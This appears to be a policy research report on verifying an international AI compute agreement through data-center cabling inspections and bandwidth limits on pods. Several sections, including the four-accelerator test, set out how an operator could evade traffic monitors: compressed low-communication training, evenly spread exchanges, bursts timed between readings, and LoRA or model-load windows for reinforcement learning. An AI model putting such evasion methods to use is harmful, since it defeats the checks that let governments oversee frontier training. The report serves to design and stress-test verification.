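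Pass-or-fail reporting works for cable traces but not for parts accounting. To find missing transceivers, inspectors have to add up deliveries and counts across all of a company's buildings, so those totals have to leave the site. A bare "fail" would also be weak evidence for a government accusing another of cheating. Photographs and notes could stay on site in a cabinet with one lock for each side, opened only in a dispute.

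The Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable for challenge inspections is far too slow for data centers. The host may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, but then has up to 108 hours to let the inspectors into the site. During that time the inspectors can watch the exits and check vehicles, but they may not search people who leave. That may be acceptable for a chemical plant, but in a data center a technician could separate the 16 pods in an hour and walk out with spare transceivers in a pocket. The rules are also largely untested, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

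### How often does handling damage a link?

When technicians move fiber cables to reach a component, the cables they touch can briefly lose data, according to Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, a Microsoft Research paper on repair robots. Araujo and colleagues treat this as inevitable during repairs. Technicians and inspectors could therefore disturb links they never meant to test.

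Unplugging a fiber can also let dirt in. Hong and colleagues call dirt a common cause of flapping, in which a link repeatedly drops and recovers. Multi-fiber connectors are especially awkward because a technician has to inspect and clean every strand. Microsoft's robot inspects eight strands in under 30 seconds, which is faster than a well-trained person. If technicians clean both ends of every cable they unplug, a trace could easily take six minutes instead of the three assumed earlier.

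Zhuo (2017) analyzed more than 300 repair tickets from Microsoft's ordinary cloud data centers. Dirty connectors accounted for 17 to 57% of the links that corrupted data, and bent or damaged fibers for 14 to 48%. The ranges are wide because technicians often tried several repairs at once without recording which one worked. Technicians were supposed to inspect each strand under a microscope before installation, but they mostly skipped this tedious step. One dirty connection corrupted data at a rate of around 1% for about three weeks, until someone cleaned it.

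These figures show what causes bad links, but none of these studies measured how often unplugging a cable creates one, which anyone drafting an agreement would need to know. Inspecting the 16-pod cluster as planned would mean unplugging about 750 cables. If one in a hundred were faulty after being reconnected, the operator would have seven or eight bad links, about as many as the cluster would normally have in three months at Alibaba's failure rate. If the rate were one in a thousand, about half of all visits would cause no lasting fault.

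The two sides could also disagree about who caused a fault, because links flap without anyone touching them. An industry projection in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* assumes that each transceiver flaps once in 300,000 hours, which would mean one flap every day and a half in this cluster. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) simulates a worst case of ten flaps a minute in a cluster with about 64,000 accelerators. At the same rate per accelerator, this cluster would have one flap every three minutes. An operator could blame inspectors for an ordinary flap, or use it as an excuse to end the visit. Both sides should record the errors on the chosen links and their neighbors for a day before and after the inspection.

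### What stops when a link drops?

A single failed link between two accelerators can stall the training or inference step that depends on it (Ding, Pradeep and Singh, 2026, *OMRC*). In training, accelerators work in lockstep, so one failed part can halt the entire job.

Newer networks handle link failures much better. Araujo and colleagues describe MRC, a method that spreads each connection's data over many paths and stops using a path when data goes missing. In one of OpenAI's clusters, links between leaf and spine switches constantly drop and recover with almost no effect on training. During a job on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty transceiver on a leaf switch repeatedly dropped four links, three of which the job was using. Training slowed by about 25% for a minute, then returned to full speed.

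The remaining weak point is the transceiver at the server. If it drops, the network card loses all its links at once and MRC can't maintain the connection. In a network with MRC, technicians could unplug cables between switches during normal operation, but should remove a server's transceivers only when the server is idle. Inspectors who want to read the serial number of one of these transceivers with their own equipment would have to wait until then.

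In a hall that only serves models, the operator can avoid most of the disruption by taking one pod out of service at a time and sending its users' requests to the others. With one pair of inspectors, each of the two pods they check completely would be unavailable for about 13 hours. The scattered traces would take another hour and a quarter per pod. A visit would use about 0.4% of the hall's monthly capacity in total, or perhaps twice that with careful cleaning. If the agreement later allowed approved training on the whole hall, the operator would have no pod to spare and would need to save the job's progress and pause it.

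The Chemical Weapons Convention requires inspections to be as unintrusive as possible while remaining effective. In a data hall, inspectors could begin by counting parts, checking empty sockets and looking for cables that leave a pod's racks, all without touching anything. They would unplug cables only after that.

### Who would inspect?

Countries could inspect each other or give the job to an international body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala sorted 99 treaty provisions from 1959 to 2015 by who does the inspecting. In treaties between two countries, the countries inspect each other in 95% of cases. In treaties with more members, 47.4% of the provisions use inspectors from an international body, about ten times the share in two-country treaties. The researchers explain that mutual inspections are harder to organize among hundreds of countries than between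 two. They add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

By that precedent, an agreement between only the United States and China would probably have them inspect each other, which would also give operators the most reason to fear spying. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars citizens of both the accusing and the accused country from the team in a challenge inspection, though the accuser may propose an observer. Countries can also reject individual inspectors, but only before they receive notice of a visit. A two-country AI agreement could borrow these rules and hire inspectors from other countries, if both governments were willing to trust them.

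Andersson Sundén and colleagues favor a new international organization, modeled on the one that enforces the chemical weapons ban, but warn that it would struggle to hire. They put inspectors' pay at the chemical weapons and nuclear agencies at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons agency also limits most staff to seven years, so it already loses experienced people.

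The pay gap matters much less for cabling inspections, because they don't require machine-learning skills and people who can do them usually earn far less than AI researchers. Inspectors in the hall need to handle fiber, recognize switches and spot false labels, and at least one should be able to read switch settings.

Machine-learning specialists would need to set the bandwidth limit and revise it when researchers find ways to train with less communication. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI inspection procedures to need continual revision because the technology changes every 6 to 24 months. A few specialists at headquarters could do this for every site. They could also advise when an operator claims that an unexpected cable between two pods is necessary for inference, a claim that a fiber technician could not judge. Chemical weapons inspectors have the right to contact their headquarters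 throughout a visit, and a data-center team would need the same right, even if the operator preferred not to allow a phone in the data hall.

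## Does a correct count show that a cluster cannot train frontier models?

Suppose an inspection correctly confirms that every cable matches the port map, there are no hidden links, and each pod has one declared uplink. Inspectors then know the maximum rate at which data can leave each pod. Whether this limit rules out frontier training depends on how much one pod can train alone and how much data pods must exchange to train together. Researchers keep reducing the amount of data pods must exchange.

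### A test on four accelerators

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a bandwidth limit in July 2026, in a project that Scher supervised at MIRI. They used two servers with two A100 accelerators each, joined by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller relative of the 405B model, the servers exchanged 2 to 3 GB/s. Text inference needed about 10 KB/s. Image generation peaked at about 700 KB/s with one request every two seconds, and video needed less because each clip took so long to compute. All inference traffic stayed below 1 MB/s, the limit they suggest for this cluster, except while a model was loading.

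They then tried to evade the monitor with DiLoCo, a training method in which each server works alone for many steps (500 in this test) before exchanging results. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the monitor still detected the training because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 MB/s.

A cheater who compressed the exchanges and spread them out evenly might have escaped detection. At 2 GB/s, the ordinary run's 10 TB would take about 83 minutes to send. DiLoCo's 100 GB, spread evenly over that time, comes to 20 MB/s, still 20 times the limit. But Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe no compression of the exchanges, and other researchers have compressed theirs more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold compression would leave 1 GB, or about 0.2 MB/s, which is less than image generation used. It would also stay under Sarbakysh and Moskvin's second alarm, set at 2 GB per hour.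 This calculation is for a model with 8 billion parameters, and traffic grows with the size of the model.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge the test's other limits. The models fit on one or two accelerators, while commercial services spread a model over dozens. The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could easily have falsified its readings. It also took readings only every 15 seconds, so a cheater could time short bursts to fall between them. The test shows a large gap between ordinary training and inference, but it provides little evidence about a determined cheater with a large cluster.

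### How low-communication training works

In DiLoCo, every pod starts with the same parameters and trains its own copy on different text. After a set number of steps, each pod subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference sums up all those steps in one set of numbers. The pods average their differences and use the result to update the shared model:

new parameters = old parameters − α × average difference

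where α sets the size of the update. (Some versions use a slightly more elaborate rule.) Every pod then continues from the new parameters. If the pods exchange results every 100 steps instead of every step, total traffic falls a hundredfold.

This version still sends everything in one burst. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) divides the model into 24 pieces and exchanges one per step while the accelerators keep computing. Traffic is then low and steady, with no bursts for an alarm to detect.

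Pods can also compress what they send. Douillard and colleagues found that 4 bits per number worked about as well as 16, but with 2 bits the model's prediction error rose by 32%. SparseLoCo, a method from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), compresses updates much more by leaving out most of the numbers. In the version used for a model called Covenant-72B, each pod divides its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The pod saves what it did not send and adds most of it to the next update, so small changes eventually get sent too.

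*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model of that name over ordinary internet connections, with compressed exchanges every 30 steps. This required sending about 2,200 times less data than exchanging 16-bit gradients at every step. Scher and Thiergart allowed for a 10,000-fold reduction when they proposed their limit in 2024, so Covenant-72B is still within that allowance. A cheater who used the same compression but exchanged data only every 500 steps would exceed it, if the model still learned well.

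### How large are these runs?

The table compares the main published runs to Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way. The last column gives the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives about 25%. Lidin and colleagues measured all the scores shown.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Connection | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Internet | 32.7% |
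| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Internet | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Internet | 67.1% |
| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo run (2026) | 12 billion | Not given | Four US regions | Not given |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | One cluster | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B shows that low-communication training can produce a useful model, though its performance is roughly that of models from 2023. Up to 20 groups took part at a time, each with at least eight B200 accelerators. They computed for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the accelerators were busy 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons with other models aren't fully controlled, because the models were trained on different text.

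Google's evidence is better controlled but comes from smaller models. Douillard and colleagues trained models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters with both Decoupled DiLoCo and ordinary training, and got similar results. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard's 2026 summary for Google DeepMind, reports that a 12-billion-parameter run used connections of 2 to 5 Gb/s. In a simulation of eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 Gb/s, compared with 198 Gb/s for ordinary training.

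All of these runs are far below the frontier. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That is about half the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty and a two-thousandth of the 10^27 that Lucid Computing uses as its example of a frontier run.

How much a bandwidth limit would slow a run like Covenant-72B depends heavily on where the agreement sets the limit. Each group in Covenant-72B sent one compressed update of about 2 GB and received up to 19 from the other groups.

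| Limit on each group's link | Time to send one update | Time to receive 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Mb/s | 4.4 hours | 83 hours |
| 10 Mb/s | 26 minutes | 8.3 hours |
| 1 Gb/s | 16 seconds | 5 minutes |

(The published figures don't fully agree. At the reported upload cap of 110 Mb/s, sending 2 GB takes 143 seconds, about twice the reported time for the whole exchange.)

With 20 minutes of computing between exchanges, a 1 Gb/s limit would barely slow the training run. At 1 Mb/s, the run would take about 250 times as long. A cheater could cut that factor to about 13 by adding up the updates in one place and compressing the total before sending it back, though the second compression might harm the model.

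### Lucid Computing's 350-fold estimate

The limit of 1 Gb/s for each 72-GPU rack is the loosest of these, yet Lucid Computing, which proposes it, estimates that training a new frontier model would take at least 350 times as long. The difference comes from the size of the model, since Lucid Computing assumes that the largest models now in service have about 6 trillion parameters and that the cheater wants to train one ten times larger.

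Such a model would not fit in a rack during training. Besides the parameters, the accelerators have to store gradients, a more precise copy of the parameters, and running averages that help set the size of each adjustment. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, puts the total at 16 bytes per parameter for a common method. Lucid Computing assumes 8, which favors the cheater, and the model still needs 480 TB. A rack has 13.5 TB of accelerator memory, or 30.5 TB with the slower memory beside it, so one copy of the model needs at least 16 racks. DiLoCo can't help much, because each pod needs a full copy.

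The cheater would have to put successive layers on successive racks and pass an intermediate result along for every token. Lucid Computing's random router makes this harder, since only about one delivery in 16 reaches a rack with the right layers. The slowdown is the traffic the training needs, divided by the useful capacity of the link:

(12,000 tokens/s × 30 crossings × 8 KB) ÷ (125 MB/s × 1/16) ≈ 370

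The 12,000 is the number of tokens a rack could process each second without a limit. Each token crosses 15 boundaries between racks in the forward pass and 15 in the backward pass. The 8 KB is the size after an assumed fourfold compression.

No one has tested this estimate, and an AI research tool produced the appendix that contains it. The slowdown would also fall to about 37-fold if the limit were 10 Gb/s. If the operator could choose which racks share a router, it could group racks with the same layers, and the slowdown could be as low as 25-fold. Lucid Computing therefore wants auditors to assign racks to routers at random and reshuffle them periodically.

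The estimated slowdown falls steeply for smaller models. If the cheater wants another model of 6 trillion parameters, two racks can hold it. A rack could then process about 120,000 tokens per second, each token would cross between racks twice, and half the deliveries would reach the right rack. The same formula gives about a 30-fold slowdown.

If the model fits in one rack, the random router gives almost no protection, because every rack needs the same merged update and can use whichever copy it receives. Wojdyla describes a model with 535 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 23 billion. Training it takes 8.6 TB of memory, which fits in one rack. An update at 4 bits per parameter is 267 GB and takes 36 minutes to send at 1 Gb/s. At the speed of Covenant-72B's accelerators, a rack could complete about 150 training steps of 4 million tokens each in that time. For comparison, INTELLECT-1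 exchanged updates every 100 steps. The racks in a hall could therefore pool their computing power with little delay.

Lucid Computing says its design doesn't aim to stop models of this size, but also that it would "deny such runs any efficient multi-pod scale-out." The second claim looks too confident. The main uncertainty is how well the method works with hundreds of racks. Douillard and colleagues found slightly worse results with 16 copies than with eight, though they expect larger models and more training text to help. The tighter limit of 10 Mb/s is a much stronger barrier, because the same exchange would take two and a half days.

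### Reinforcement learning

The calculations so far cover training a model from scratch. Developers also improve existing models through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as a programming problem, and software scores the results. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that most of this work is inference. The pods could make the attempts and send them out as ordinary text, while a much smaller cluster elsewhere calculated the adjustments. Inspectors would find every cable in its declared place. Lucid Computing estimates that a rack can generate about 100,000 tokens per second, so 100 racks could produce a trillion tokens of attempts or other training text in about 28 hours.

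The cheater's difficulty is getting the new parameters back into the pods. Sending a trillion parameters at one byte each takes 2.2 hours at 1 Gb/s and 93 days at 1 Mb/s. But a method called LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Sending a thousandth as many parameters, at two bytes each, would take 16 seconds at 1 Gb/s and 4.4 hours at 1 Mb/s.

A cheating operator could also load the latest parameters whenever the agreement lets it open the link at full speed to load a model. To prevent this, inspectors would have to check that the file going in is an approved model, which they can't do by examining cables. A pod with enough memory could also do reinforcement learning entirely by itself, and no limit on its link would prevent it.

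Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open how much a model could improve this way under a bandwidth limit. Lucid Computing excludes reinforcement learning within a single pod from its estimate. Until someone tests this, a correct count is much weaker evidence that a cluster cannot improve existing models than that it cannot train new ones.

### Does serving need fast links between racks?

An agreement must also let the data center do its permitted work, and serving a model may need more than a slow link that carries only text. A model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it reads the prompt and stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, reading the cache at every step.

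Prefill and decode suit different hardware. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, Carson and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples AMD's Helios for prefill and Cerebras's very large chips for decode. An operator who splits the phases this way has to move the cache from one machine to the other.

The cache is far larger than the text. A model with Covenant-72B's published design stores about 328 KB of cache for each token, at 16 bits per number, while the token itself takes about two bytes. A prompt of 100,000 tokens would need 33 GB of cache, though Covenant-72B doesn't support prompts that long and many newer designs store less per token. Moving the 33 GB takes less than a second over a 400 Gb/s backend link, more than four minutes at 1 Gb/s, and three days at 1 Mb/s.

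Very long prompts are a second reason for fast links. Madhavan and colleagues describe racks that each hold a full copy of a model and handle short prompts independently. Several racks split a long prompt and exchange intermediate results. If one rack processed a prompt that four now share, the user could wait up to four times as long for the first word. The hall could still process about as many prompts in total, because the other three racks would be free for other users.

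Madhavan and colleagues also modeled a faster network, with four times the bandwidth per accelerator and 1,152 accelerators in one scale-up network instead of 72. On current hardware, it sped up prefill by up to 2.2 times for prompts of 8,000 tokens, 2.9 times for 128,000 and 2.3 times for a million. They presented this work for Lightmatter, which sells optical links. The figures are modeled, not measured, and they compare a fast network with a faster one, so they don't show what an operator would lose by removing the backend. The 8,000-token result is for an AI model that fits in one rack, where the benefit comes from faster links inside the rack.

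Spreading the experts of a mixture-of-experts model across accelerators is less of a problem for now. It creates heavy traffic because each token goes to a few experts in every layer, but this traffic stays inside the rack if the whole model fits there. Lucid Computing estimates that a model with 6 trillion parameters takes up 6 TB during serving, less than half of a rack's accelerator memory.

Lucid Computing's random router also adds computation, because it may send each new message in a conversation to a rack that has no stored context and must read the whole conversation again. Suppose an AI agent works through 20 turns, each adding 5,000 tokens. The model reads 100,000 tokens in total with a stored cache and 1,050,000 without one. Lucid Computing says the effect on performance needs more research. It also wants web searches and other tools to run outside the pods, and calls its restrictions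 on what a pod may do the most burdensome requirement for developers.

Removing the backend would therefore do little harm to short chats with a model that fits in one rack, and considerably more to work with long documents and agents. Neither Lucid Computing nor Madhavan and colleagues measured the effect on a commercial service. Operators could reasonably argue for larger pods, which would also help a cheater.

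### How much can one pod train alone?

A single 72-GPU rack could train a model like Covenant-72B with no outside link. If its GPUs ran at the speed Lidin and colleagues report for their accelerators, training would take about 144 days.

The table shows what larger pods would allow. The second row is the pod that Madhavan and colleagues modeled, assuming the same memory and speed per accelerator as in the first row. The longer times use Covenant-72B's computing speed, and the shorter ones use Lucid Computing's more generous assumption. Model sizes are calculated at 16 bytes per parameter, with no memory set aside for intermediate results, so the real maximum is lower.

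| Accelerators in the pod | Largest model it could train | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | About 840 billion parameters | 40 to 300 days | 110 to 830 years |
| 1,152 | About 13 trillion parameters | 2.5 to 19 days | 7 to 52 years |

A perfectly isolated rack could thus reach the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty within a year, and the larger pod could in less than three weeks. An agreement can't rely on wiring to enforce a ceiling that low. A run of 10^27 operations is out of reach for one pod of either size unless chips become much faster.

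The larger pod would also undermine part of Lucid Computing's argument, because it could hold the full training state of a model with 6 trillion parameters, and the traffic between layers would then never cross a limited link. The agreement should therefore define a pod by its total computing power and memory. If it defined a pod as one rack or one scale-up network, the permitted amount of training could grow sixteenfold when the manufacturer released a new product.

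### The frontend needs its own limit

Removing the backend network does little by itself to prevent training, because a GB300 rack's frontend could easily carry the gradients of DeepSeek-R1. Limiting the data rate is much more effective. Sending a full set of those gradients would take three hours at 1 Gb/s, 12 days at 10 Mb/s and 124 days at 1 Mb/s. Inspectors still need the cable count, because the limit can't slow traffic on a cable that bypasses it.

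The bandwidth limit should be as low as the permitted service allows, but images and video need more bandwidth than text. If every pod gets enough for images, as in Lucid Computing's design, the pods that handle only text have far more than they need, and a cheater can use the excess. An agreement could allow text pods less bandwidth and set separate limits for incoming and outgoing data.

A pod that generates video needs a fast outgoing link but only a slow incoming one, and a pod that analyzes video needs the reverse. Low-communication training needs both directions, because each pod has to send its update and receive the merged one. Reinforcement learning depends mainly on the incoming link, because the pod sends out its attempts as text, which needs little bandwidth, but has to receive the new parameters. Pods that analyze video would therefore need the closest checks on incoming data.
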